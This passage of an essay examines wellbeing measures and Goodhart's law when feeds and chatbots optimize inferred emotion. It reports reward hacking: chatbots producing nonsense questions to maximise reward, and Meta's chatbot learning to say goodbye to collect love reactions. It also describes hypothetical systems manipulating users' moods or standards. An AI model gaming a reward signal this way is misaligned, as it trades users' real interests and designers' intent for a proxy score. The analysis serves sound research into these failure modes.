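The two scores moved in opposite directions over time. The probability of a positive happiness score was 4 points lower in 2022 than in 2014, while the probability of a positive life-satisfaction score was 12 points higher. In the paper's interpretation, happiness is the more volatile of the two, reacting to shocks such as the pandemic, while satisfaction changes slowly. These estimates don't fit that interpretation very well, since satisfaction moved further. Happiness may have moved less partly because nearly all counties had positive happiness scores to begin with, and probabilities close to 100% tend to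 change less.

The scores don't show that rural Americans are more satisfied, because they describe tweets, and the paper suggests that people in cities may write more expressively. It also warns that in some of the poorest rural counties the scores may reflect group identity more than wellbeing. Iacus and colleagues caution that the index measures how readily people express wellbeing online, not how common it is in the population. The rural-urban comparison is therefore better evidence of how the measures differ than of how wellbeing differs between counties. A platform trying to find users who need help would look in rural areas if it scored happiness and in cities if it scored satisfaction.

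### Does feeling good amount to wellbeing?

Hedonists, who believe that wellbeing is simply feeling good, can accept all these findings and conclude that life satisfaction is the worse measure.

1. Only a person's experiences can make their life better or worse for them.
2. Experiences do so only by being pleasant or unpleasant.
3. The pleasantness of different moments adds up.

Conclusion: a person's wellbeing over a period is the total pleasantness of their experiences during it.

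In 1999 Kahneman turned this idea into a method of measurement that he called "objective happiness". If u(t) is how good or bad someone feels at time t, their objective happiness from time 0 to time T is

H = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt

which researchers can estimate from many momentary reports. The reports are subjective, but a fixed rule combines them, so the person's overall impression of the period plays no part. The sum makes sense only if the scale has a true zero, where feelings are neither good nor bad, and if equal steps on it mean equal differences in feeling. Kahneman later moved to a hybrid view on which people's evaluations of their lives count as well.

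Hedonism supports Maria's network less than it might seem to, because it counts the total pleasure over her whole life. A post that delights her for a minute and keeps her awake for an hour can leave her worse off. Anderson and colleagues mention people who enjoy scrolling and snacking while knowing that neither is good for them. A hedonist could agree with such people, because the habit may reduce their total pleasure. So even if the strong version of the second premise is true, a score for the next post is only a proxy for lifetime pleasure.

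Each of the main rival theories conflicts with one of the premises. According to life-satisfaction theories, Maria's life goes well to the extent that she judges it to be going well by her own standards. This contradicts premise 2, because she may care more about her work than her mood. According to desire theories, people's lives go well when they get what they want. This contradicts premise 1, because people want more than experiences. Maria wants her friends to be loyal, not just to seem loyal. Objective-list theories also contradict premise 1, because they count things such as friendship, knowledge and achievement as good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. This view draws partly on Aristotle's idea of flourishing through virtuous activity. A survey question about worthwhile activities cannot measure flourishing in Aristotle's sense, since someone can feel that a pointless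 or harmful project is worthwhile.

### Five test cases

Anderson and colleagues note that a woman in labour may be in severe pain and extremely happy at the same time. A hedonist can say that the moment is good on balance, but a single rating from unpleasant to pleasant would have to combine the pain and the happiness, and the camera would probably record only the grimace. Kahneman and Deaton's data count against the hedonist's other possible reply, that a few hours of pain matter little beside the years of joy that follow. Their respondents with children at home reported more stress, worry and sadness than otherwise similar people, hardly more positive affect, and slightly lower life ratings on the ladder. If parents are right that having children made their lives better, neither the affect questions nor the ladder detected the improvement, although the question about worthwhile activities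 might.

Grief is a harder case for hedonists. Suppose Maria's sister dies, and a pill with no side effects would restore Maria's usual cheerfulness by the next morning. Many people would refuse it. Desire theorists can explain this by saying that Maria wants to mourn, and objective-list theorists can say that mourning is part of having loved someone. A hedonist can reply that people who refuse are still imagining side effects, such as a family appalled by Maria's good mood, or that refusing something doesn't show it would be bad for you. Life-satisfaction theories don't clearly do better, because Maria's satisfaction would probably fall along with her mood, and the pill might restore that too.

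A hard training programme can bring months of fatigue and anxiety for the sake of something the trainee values. Hedonists can justify it by the pleasure it later brings. But suppose a trainee nurse dies a week before she qualifies. A hedonist must then conclude that the programme made her life worse, unless she enjoyed it more than the alternatives. A desire theorist would say that her main wish went unfulfilled, but that she also wanted to spend those years trying. An objective-list theorist could count the skills she acquired as a benefit. Surveyed during the course, she might well have reported low affect, fair life satisfaction and a strong sense of purpose.

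A man might be cheerful and satisfied because he believes, falsely, that his wife loves him and his colleagues respect him, and he might never find out. Hedonism and simple life-satisfaction theories both imply that he is as well off as an equally cheerful and satisfied man whose beliefs are true. To avoid this implication, the philosopher L. W. Sumner added to the life-satisfaction theory a requirement that a person's satisfaction be informed and autonomous. Desire theories give the more intuitive answer, that the deceived man is worse off, without an added requirement, because he wants to be loved and isn't. Hedonists reply that real deceptions tend to come out and cause pain, so our intuitions about a perfect one may be unreliable. The case is also a problem for survey researchers, because both men would give the same answers to every question in the table of instruments, including the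 one about worthwhile activities.

Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment from 1974, is an extreme case of deception. The machine could give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or making friends, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would not know you were in it. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experiences. If refusing is reasonable, something other than experience matters to how our lives go.

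Hedonists have two main replies to Nozick's experience machine argument. People can want things that don't make them better off, so a preference for reality may not be a fact about wellbeing. People who refuse to plug in may also be reacting to the upheaval. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along, and roughly half chose to stay. This weakens Nozick's argument, since a strong preference for reality should have made nearly everyone leave. It doesn't support hedonism either, because a hedonist would expect people to choose whichever life felt better, and many seem to have cared about keeping the life they knew.

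### What momentary reports avoid and what they miss

The best reason to prefer momentary affect is that people are bad at summarising their own experience. In a 1993 experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, participants held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed slightly but remained unpleasant. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it involved more pain. They remembered how the trial ended much better than how long it lasted. Killingsworth's method avoids this problem because people report only how they feel at that moment and the researcher does the averaging.

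Momentary reports also depend less on comparison and framing. People judge their lives against a standard, and that standard varies. *Two Americas of Well-Being* suggests lower expectations as one possible reason rural users express higher satisfaction. The OECD advises against asking about life satisfaction straight after questions on health or household finances, because those questions can change how people interpret it. *Income, personality, and subjective financial well-being* notes that passing moods and whatever is on someone's mind can also influence their ratings. "How do you feel right now?" leaves less room for these effects, though people still have to decide what counts as "very good". If the network wanted to know what Maria's evenings on the app are like, momentary reports would be a better guide than an annual survey.

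Whether those evenings are good for her is a separate question. People knowingly accept feeling worse to raise children, finish degrees and look after sick relatives. If affect were the whole of wellbeing and the bad feelings never led to better ones, all of these people would be making a mistake, which is implausible. The weak version of the second premise is more plausible, since usual mood probably correlates moderately with life satisfaction. But the correlation is between people, so it doesn't show that raising Maria's mood would raise her life satisfaction. Her mood on a given day also depends heavily on things like company, headaches and the day of the week, which have much less to do with how she judges her life.

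Life satisfaction also has faults, some of which mirror those of affect. It can rest on false beliefs, as the deceived man's does. A person who has been poor for decades may be satisfied because they have stopped expecting anything better. The economist Amartya Sen raised this problem with using people's own contentment to judge how they are doing. The ratings can also understate daily suffering. In the Gallup data, headaches were associated with a large loss of positive affect but a comparatively small drop on the ladder, so someone with frequent headaches might rate her life nearly as highly as anyone else while feeling wretched on many days. Because the rating depends on a comparison, a feed could in principle raise Maria's rating by showing her people whose lives are going worse than hers.

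## Why an accurate measure can fail once a system works to raise it

Even if inferred affect tracked Maria's feelings and her feelings tracked her wellbeing, the third premise could still be false, because both relationships might stop holding once the network ranked posts by the score. Better emotion-reading software would remove only some of the general reasons to expect this.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

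In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), the social scientist Donald Campbell noticed the problem first, and independently. Under Campbell's law, the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. On Maria's network, the cheerfulness score might become less accurate and the conversations might get worse, because people would learn that nobody sees their gloomy posts.

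Neither law explains why the regularity collapses. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest variant. If a score equals the thing we care about plus some random error, picking the highest scores also selects for large overestimates. The posts at the top of Maria's feed would include many that are good for her and many that the software overrates, so on average they would be less good for her than they look. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any imperfect measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that it is also the easiest variant to deal with, because anyone who knows roughly how large the errors are can discount the scores accordingly.

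In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between score and goal holds over the ordinary range and breaks down outside it. Posts with two exclamation marks may come from happier people than posts with none, but a post with forty doesn't necessarily come from someone happier still. Extreme scores can also have different causes from ordinary ones. A person who writes elated messages all night may be having a manic episode.

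Causal Goodhart occurs when a system changes the score, or something that connects it to the goal, in a way that breaks the relationship between them. People who have spent an evening with friends tend to feel good and to post group photos. If the network prompts Maria to repost an old group photo, her score rises even though she spent the evening alone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from chatbots. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model (a model that predicts how people would rate an answer) might learn to favour length. Training a chatbot to score highly on that model would then produce longer answers that are no better.

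Adversarial Goodhart requires other people with their own goals. Once publishers learn that the network promotes posts that draw cheerful replies, they will post things like "Type YAY if you love your mum". Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category. It is named after a story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

### What selection achieves when nothing else changes

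Regressional Goodhart on its own is fairly harmless, and its size is easy to calculate. Suppose the network can choose among many posts to show Maria. Each post has a score S, the predicted cheerfulness of what she writes next, and an effect W on her wellbeing. Measure both in standard deviations above their averages. If S and W are jointly normal (together they form a two-dimensional bell curve) and have a correlation of r, then posts that score k have an average effect of

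E[W | S = k] = r × k

This is the straight-line prediction of W from S, whose slope is r when both are measured in standard deviations. The table uses r = 0.25.

| Posts chosen | Average score (k) | Average gain in wellbeing (r × k) |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.44 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| Top 0.01% | 3.96 | 0.99 |

A measure that correlates 0.25 with wellbeing is a poor one, accounting for only about 6% of the variation. Choosing the top 1% of posts by that measure would still yield a surprisingly large gain of 0.67 standard deviations, compared with 2.67 if the posts were chosen by wellbeing itself. About a quarter of the posts chosen by the measure would be worse for Maria than an average post.

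However, r has to relate each post's score to the post's effect on Maria, which the validation studies didn't measure, and even its sign is uncertain. Across US counties, the correlation between positive words and life satisfaction was −0.21. A correlation across counties may not hold for posts, but if r were also −0.21, choosing the top 1% of posts would lower Maria's wellbeing by 0.56.

The correlation between score and wellbeing can fall even when choosing posts by score improves wellbeing. Among the top 1% of posts, the correlation is only 0.08, because their scores hardly differ. An auditor who looked only at those posts might wrongly conclude that the score was useless. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses "benign" for cases like this, where the measure stops being informative among the top options but the goal keeps improving. In the weak version,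 the goal stays below its maximum however hard one optimizes the measure, and in the strong version, the goal falls towards its minimum.

They also drop the assumption that errors are unrelated to the goal. Let a be the variance of wellbeing, b the variance of the error, and c the covariance between them. When a system accepts only posts that score above a high threshold m, average wellbeing is approximately

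m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

This is r × k again, in the original units. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error does, which guarantees that a + c is positive. Inferred affect probably doesn't meet this condition. If r is 0.25 and the errors are independent, the error has 15 times the variance of wellbeing. When the error is that large, a negative covariance between it and wellbeing can make wellbeing fall as the score rises. For example, if a = 1, b = 9 and c = −2, wellbeing falls by one point for every six points the score rises. That could happen if the software's overestimates were largest for the posts that hurt Maria most. She may be lonely and feel worse each time she types "so happy for you both!" under an engagement announcement.

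### When a system can change the error

The formula describes a choice among posts like those researchers studied when they measured r. But a feed or a chatbot can also affect what people write. Suppose, with invented numbers, that designers need 20 hours to raise both Maria's wellbeing and her score by one point, perhaps by helping her find people she comes to like. They need only two hours to raise her score alone by one point, by offering her ready-made replies with exclamation marks. With 100 hours, they could raise both her wellbeing and her score by 5 points, or raise her score by 50 points and leave her wellbeing unchanged. A team judged on the score would choose the ready-made replies.

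It makes no difference here whether the original correlation was 0.25 or 0.95. The correlation shows how wellbeing and error varied before anyone tried to change them, so it doesn't show how hard each is to change.

Wellbeing can also fall. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that when a measure omits something important, a system optimizing the measure will give up any amount of what was omitted for even the smallest gain in the measure. Keeping Maria up for an extra hour counts as an improvement if it raises her score by 0.1, because the score doesn't include sleep.

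El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulated a recommender whose designers underestimate how much it changes its user. Each item of content is a number, as is the user's taste, which drifts towards what the user has already seen. After each item, the user asks for a higher or a lower number. El-Mhamdi and Hoang generated 100,000 candidate algorithms that differ in how far they move in response to these requests. For each one, they calculated the user's total satisfaction over 100 rounds, both for the real user and for the user the designers imagine, whose taste drifts much less.

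In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation, estimated and real satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 across the candidate algorithms. The algorithm with the highest estimate, 61,099, delivered 986, while the best one available delivered 56,539. This is partly due to the satisfaction formula, in which missing the user's taste by 0.1 gives about a thousandth of the satisfaction of a perfect match. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't treat the simulation as compelling evidence about real recommenders. It does show that the highest-scoring option can be terrible even when the measure has a 0.8 correlation with the goal.

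### Heavy-tailed errors

Even a system that only selects can go wrong if very large errors are common enough. If errors are normally distributed, an error at least five standard deviations too high occurs about once in 3.5 million cases. Heavy-tailed distributions produce extreme errors much more often. Under a power law, for example, each doubling of an error's size divides its probability by a fixed number.

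Suppose that number is eight. Then errors above any large value x average 1.5x. Suppose also that posts benefit Maria by between 0 and 1 points, and that the network shows her only posts that score at least 10. A post with no benefit needs an error of at least 10 to be shown. Such errors average 15, so the posts she sees that have no benefit score 15 on average. A post with the full benefit of 1 needs an error of at least 9. Such errors average 13.5, so the posts she sees that have the full benefit score 14.5 on average. Among the posts she sees, those with no benefit therefore score higher on average.

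El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that in this kind of case the correlation among top-scoring options becomes negative. As selection gets stricter, the average benefit first rises, then drops back to what choosing at random would give. They also offer a rule of thumb for how strict one can safely be:

- With a correlation of 0.9, select no more strictly than roughly the top half.
- With 0.99, go no further than the top 14%.
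- To select the top 1%, have a correlation of 0.99995.

No method of inferring emotion comes close to these figures. But the rule applies when errors are heavy-tailed and the benefit has a fixed maximum. If the errors are normally distributed, selection can go much further. If the benefits have heavier tails than the errors, most of the highest-scoring options really are excellent, and strict selection works very well.

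Selection can do harm if the largest errors belong to the worst options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero at every level of the goal, yet the goal gets worse without limit as selection gets stricter. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, large errors occur where the goal is low, and lighter tails make the harm worse. Doubling the required score divides the goal by four for one fairly heavy tail and by sixteen for a lighter one. So a designer can't rely on light tails without knowing how the errors relate to the goal.

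The same problem can affect a cheerfulness score that runs only from 0 to 10, because the error is the difference between score and wellbeing, and wellbeing can fall a very long way. Suppose a chatbot persuades a man to stop taking medication he needs, and he thanks it warmly. His message might score 9 while his wellbeing falls sharply. El-Mhamdi and Hoang discuss this possibility, in which the error has a heavy upper tail because the goal has a heavy lower tail, though they call the discussion speculative. Even if such cases were very rare, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would produce some, and a study of a few hundred users would probably miss them.

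Maier and colleagues conclude that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems under continued optimization. That goes well beyond their theorems, which cover particular families of distributions, and showing that it applies to a feed would require data on the tails. They argue more convincingly that nobody can work out in advance where further optimization starts to do harm, because that would require a precise description of the true goal. The correlations in validation studies can't identify that point, since two scores can both have an r of 0.25 while one has normal errors and the other has heavy-tailed ones.

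### Four ways to raise the score without helping anyone

If engineers reward an algorithm for the score, it will drift towards whatever raises the score, for whatever reason, even if they didn't plan this.

The most obvious way to raise the measure is to elicit cheerful words. The network can show Maria engagement announcements, suggest replies such as "Amazing!", or ask "What made you smile today?" People answer questions about good things with positive words, however they feel. Training a chatbot on its users' love reactions would similarly reward it for soliciting them.

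The network can also change who speaks. Suppose it has 1,000 posters, of whom 800 have a mood of 7 and 200 have a mood of 3, and that the software reads all of them perfectly. The average is

(800 × 7 + 200 × 3) / 1,000 = 6.2

Now 100 of the unhappy posters fall silent, perhaps because the feed has stopped showing their posts to anyone and they no longer get replies. The average becomes

(800 × 7 + 100 × 3) / 900 = 6.56

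The measured average rises even though nobody is happier. If losing their audience lowers the mood of the 100 silent people from 3 to 2, the true average across all 1,000 people falls to 6.1 while the measured average still rises to 6.56. Inferring mood from posts more accurately would not correct this, because the people whose mood fell don't post. Similarly, if the system recruited another 1,000 people with a mood of 7 to the original network, its average would rise to 6.6 without any change in the lives of existing users.

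A third way to raise the score is to lift mood now in a way that lowers it later. Say a run of funny videos after midnight raises Maria's mood by two points for an hour, and the lost sleep lowers it by a quarter of a point for the 16 hours she is awake the next day. She gains 2 point-hours and loses 4. A score based on her next post counts only the gain. The software inferred her mood correctly, but it took the measurement before her mood fell. Another problem arises when a system is rewarded for improvement rather than good mood, as in the feed that Jain and colleagues designed. A user has to be in a negative state to leave it, so a system that could influence when people became unhappy might get more reward by letting them relapse.

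Finally, a system can change the person's standards. Maria might feel better because she has stopped expecting her friends to call, or has given up on finding a job she likes. Her reports would be sincere, and the software could read them perfectly. This is the hardest of the four to judge, because lowering one's expectations is sometimes wise. Therapists help perfectionists do it, and people with chronic illnesses often have to. But those people generally know their standards are changing and want them to. Maria didn't choose to have her feed lower her standards, and she may never notice that it has.

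### National happiness indices

In *The use of happiness research for public policy*, the economists Frey and Stutzer (2011) argue that if a government set out to maximise a national happiness index, both officials and citizens would manipulate it. Officials could change the weights of its components, and decide whether to include prisoners, people with mental illnesses and illegal residents, and how to treat people who don't respond. If the index still looked bad, they could publish a new one. Citizens could report less happiness than they felt if unhappy regions received more money.

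Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, conclude that a happiness index can no longer be trusted to reflect people's true happiness once it becomes a policy goal. Their evidence comes from other statistics. In the 1980s the British government tied its headline unemployment figure to the number of people claiming benefits, then repeatedly changed who could claim. All but one of the changes lowered the figure. Some European governments used creative accounting to qualify for the euro. Their conclusion seems a little too strong, because although the British figures became misleading, a sharp rise in claims presumably still meant that people were losing their jobs.

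A company that runs a feed is in a similar position to those governments, but under less scrutiny. It chooses the score, the software and the pool of users, and it can change all of them without telling anyone, whereas economists could count the changes to British unemployment figures. Inferred affect has one advantage over a survey, because people can't deliberately slant the results if they don't know they are being measured. That advantage disappears once they find out. If Maria learned that gloomy posts got her a gentler feed, she might write more of them.

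Frey and Stutzer also point out that maximising an index does not settle how to treat adaptation. Suppose two people suffer the same injury in a car accident, and one becomes happy again much sooner. A court that considered only happiness would award her less, so she would have a reason to pretend to be miserable. A network designed to maximise the total gain in mood would likewise neglect users who get used to bad treatment, since helping them would add little to the score.

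They don't oppose measuring happiness. They think the data can inform voters and public debate. They suggest that an agency independent of government should collect the data, but note that nobody has tested how well this would work. Happiness is still being proposed as a policy goal. *Optimizing for happiness in EU technology policy* recommends adding it to the European Union's existing goals of protecting rights and promoting innovation.

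### Manufactured smiles

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that relatively simple machines learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result as the basic values of far more intelligent machines, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, asked in a draft book chapter whether such a machine, if powerful enough, would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

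Hibbard (2006) objected in *Reply to AIRisk* that this scenario contradicts itself, because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky (2006), in the email thread *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that intelligence wasn't the issue. While the machine is too weak to make molecular smileys, its trainers can't teach it that they don't count. Once it can make them, it is too late to correct it. In a later email, Yudkowsky distinguished telling two things apart from classifying them as people would want. Suppose the trainers label three human smiles as positive and various dogs, cats and boats as negative. If the machine then sees a smiley, it can easily tell that it isn't a human face. But "human smiles are positive" and "anything smile-shaped is positive" both fit the training examples, and nothing in the new picture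 shows which rule the trainers meant.

Hibbard answered that people mostly agree about how to classify things, which is how they understand one another. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn that consensus if it were rewarded for classifying things as people do, and people agree that a smiley isn't a human being. By then, Hibbard had abandoned hard-wired recognition. In his newer design, one process keeps relearning how to recognize happiness, guided by people's agreement, while another learns how to bring it about. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would recur with the measure of agreement, because tiny speakers playing "Yes! Good job!" might count as people agreeing.

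Hibbard was right that an intelligent system can learn what people mean, and today's language models can explain why a smiley isn't a happy person. But Yudkowsky's argument holds, at least against the original 2001 proposal, because the reward there comes from a simple recogniser that stays fixed while the system pursuing the reward becomes much more capable. If a company rewarded a chatbot using the smile detector that Poh and colleagues built, the chatbot's understanding of happiness would have no effect on the reward.

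Relearning deals with part of the problem if the people whose agreement counts remain free of the system's influence. It doesn't deal with cases where the machine uses the wrong means to make real people smile, such as drugging them. For such cases, Hibbard also wanted the machine to model what produces long-term happiness in each person, give more weight to unhappiness than to happiness, and count dead people as maximally unhappy so that it has no reason to kill miserable people. Yudkowsky compared these refinements to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

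The condition about the dead addresses a real flaw in averages. If the network counted the 100 people who stopped posting as 0, the average would fall from 6.2 to 5.9 instead of rising to 6.56. But the network could then raise its average by keeping everyone posting, including people who would be happier offline. The condition about long-term happiness also addresses a real flaw, but smiles, voices and posts are a poor guide to long-term happiness, so anyone who adopts that condition needs a different measure.

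### When gentle optimization still helps

Defenders of inferred affect can reply, often correctly, that these problems concern extreme optimization, and that a fair measure will do some good if a system optimizes it only mildly. With r = 0.25, choosing the top 10% of posts gains 0.44, while choosing the top 0.01% gains only 0.99. Gains slow as selection tightens, so a cautious designer gives up relatively little. Even in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law case, selection helps up to a point. *Embedded Agency* similarly notes that typical options avoid extremal Goodhart, and that optimizing too hard leads away from typical options.

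The reply works only if r is positive for the effect on the person concerned and the system chooses among things that would have existed anyway. None of the options should be disastrous, and the people who produce them shouldn't gain much by gaming the score. Suppose Maria's network takes the 20 posts her friends wrote today and moves the three that seem most likely to cheer her up to the top. The network can't prompt anyone to write differently, her friends don't know about the rule, and the worst likely outcome is that she reads about a holiday before the layoffs. If r is positive, she will probably be slightly better off.

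A chatbot trained for thousands of steps to raise its users' inferred mood meets hardly any of these conditions. It writes its own messages, so it isn't limited to what people would have said anyway. It influences users' replies, which the software scores. Some messages it could write, such as encouragement to stop taking medication, would be disastrous.

Gentle optimization can also add up. Moving three posts is a mild intervention, but the network's engineers might test 1,000 design changes each year and keep the ten that raise inferred mood most. Unlike a friend's post, a new design can change what people write, who keeps posting and how late they stay up. YouTube's engineers raised watch time through many small changes of this kind. Whether a company is optimizing gently therefore depends on all its uses of the score, including choosing which design changes to keep, not just on how it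 ranks posts.

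## What happened when emotional signals were the thing being raised

Several companies and research groups have tried to raise an emotional signal, or have changed a system and measured the effect on one. The signal usually moved as they hoped. The most useful experiments also recorded something else, such as users' ratings, completed tasks or reported mood.

### Facebook's altered feeds

The largest experiment tested whether a feed can change the emotion in its users' posts. Adam Kramer, who had built Facebook's happiness index, published it with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. For one group, it hid some of their friends' posts that contained a positive word from the LIWC lists, and for another,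 it hid some that contained a negative word. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random.

People who saw fewer positive posts then used fewer positive words, by 0.1 percentage points, and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts used fewer negative words, by 0.07 percentage points, and slightly more positive ones. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations, which would move an average user from the 50th percentile to the 49th. Facebook could detect such a small change only because the sample was very large.

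Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions spread through the feed, but they measured only words. Someone who reads less about weddings may write less about them without feeling any different. The effect on mood could also have been larger than the effect on words. If word counts correlated at 0.1 with mood, and the words changed only because people's moods did, the effect on mood would have been 0.2, which is small but not negligible. Nobody asked the users how they felt, so the experiment can't show which happened.

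People whose feeds lost positive posts also wrote about 3% fewer words over the week. A score based on the share of positive words would not reflect this drop, but a company that sells advertising would notice it. That gives the company a commercial reason to show cheerful posts whether or not they do anyone any good.

### Drawings that made people smile

Raising an emotional signal worked well in one early experiment. In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) used viewers' smiles to improve a program that draws things like cats, crabs and rhinoceroses. To check what facial expressions meant in this setting, they first had seven people view 30 drawings in front of a webcam and rate them, and used software to score their expressions. The ratings correlated at 0.58 with contentment and at −0.58 with concentration, which tends to look like a frown. The researchers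 then recorded 28 people's reactions to 334 drawings, trained one network to predict the reactions, and trained another to adjust the drawings so that the predicted reactions improved.

New viewers, who didn't know which program had made which drawing, showed more amusement and less sadness at the adjusted ones. In a separate test, 79 people compared pairs of drawings and preferred the adjusted ones 2,843 times to 1,770, or 62% of the time. This test was an independent check because the researchers had trained the program on viewers' facial expressions, not their stated preferences. The adjusted cats had larger, smiling faces, which might be an easy way to get a smile, but the adjusted rhinoceroses were also easier to recognise.

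The program was fairly likely to succeed because its task was to produce drawings that people like, and a smile at a drawing is reasonably direct evidence of liking. The program could only draw, so it had few ways to get a smile except by drawing something pleasing. The signal was still noisy. People smiled at the idea of an AI making drawings or at their own faces on the screen, and one smiled broadly at a scribble. Their faces also showed more sadness as they saw more drawings, perhaps because they were bored. Liking a drawing is an attitude, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether smiles could guide a system meant to improve people's lives.

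### Chatbots rewarded for sentiment and laughter

Jaques and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on a reward with seven parts. Three depended on the user's emotions: the sentiment of the user's messages (with a weight of 0.142), an improvement in sentiment during the conversation (0.142) and laughter (0.153). Together they made up 44% of the reward. The other parts rewarded asking questions, staying on topic, and getting people to write more and talk for longer. A follow-up paper, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), reduced the share for the user's sentiment and laughter to 20% and added rewards for the chatbot's own positive sentiment and for not repeating itself.

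In both studies, the researchers recorded people talking to more than 40 earlier chatbots and trained the new ones on the recordings. A chatbot trained only to maximise the reward quickly exploited it. It asked a question in every message and made every message as long as possible, producing nonsense such as "where did you say to me?" The researchers therefore added a penalty for departing from ordinary language. For each word, the quantity to maximise was

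r/c + log p − log π

where r is the reward, p is the probability that the original language model gave the word, π is the probability that the chatbot now gives it, and c is a constant, which they set to 2. If training makes a word ten times as likely as it was, the penalty is log 10, or about 2.3, so the change pays only if it brings more than 4.6 in reward.

In the 2020 study, 80 online workers talked to the chatbots and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The table compares the sum of those ratings with the sentiment and laughter that software detected in the workers' messages.

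| Chatbot | Detected sentiment and laughter (SD from average) | Users' total rating (5 to 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with no reward training | −0.04 | 16.0 |
| Reward, no penalty | 0.01 | 8.7 |
| Reward and penalty, first version | 0.10 | 12.2 |
| Reward and penalty, second version | 0.25 | 11.3 |

The chatbot that got the most positive reactions scored almost five points lower than the original. The largest drop was in its diversity rating, from 4.05 to 2.30. Jaques and colleagues suspect that it kept to the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards in the recordings.

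Emotional rewards didn't cause all of the damage. The researchers also trained eight chatbots on a single signal each, seven of them on parts of the combined reward and one on users' up and down votes. All eight scored below the original, including those rewarded for asking questions or staying on topic. Training small models on about 45,000 exchanges evidently did some harm whatever the reward was. The chatbot rewarded only for users' sentiment scored 14.4, about average for the eight.

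The chatbot rewarded for its own cheerfulness got the most positive reactions of the eight but the lowest rating, 12.1. The margins of error are wide, at about two points either way, but the result is plausible because people tend to answer a cheerful message cheerfully even if they find the conversation tedious.

### Love reactions at Meta

The most informative case comes from Meta AI, a chatbot with real users. Users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction, but only about 0.1% of replies get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) made hearts a training target.

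Hearts were preferred to thumbs-ups partly because hearts better predicted whether new users would come back. When the share of replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher on a user's first day, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-ups, the figure was 5%. But people who like a chatbot will naturally both give it hearts and return to it, so the correlation doesn't show that getting more hearts out of people would make them more satisfied.

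The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict how likely each was to get a heart. Given one reply that got a heart and one that didn't, the model scored the first higher about 85% of the time. It was even better at comparing whole chatbots. The researchers had it score replies from ten earlier versions of Meta AI to the same 10,000 prompts, then averaged the scores for each version. The averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts when Meta tested those versions on live users.

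None of those ten versions had been trained to raise the heart score. Han and colleagues then trained three new versions with different weights for that score but the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
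| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger increase was from 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 replies. The smaller one is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to almost 19%. Both changes reduced helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness score comes from another reward model, trained on the judgements of paid annotators, so it doesn't show that users found the replies less helpful.

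The rise in goodbyes is a clear case of the chatbot eliciting the trace without helping anyone, one of the four routes to a higher score described earlier. People often give a heart to end a conversation on a friendly note, and in the training data replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight on the heart reward answered gibberish with one farewell after another. Even the version with the lower weight answered one user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the version without the heart reward. When one user was having a bad day, the original ended its reply by asking what was on the user's mind, while the retrained version ended by saying that tough times are temporary and listing resources.

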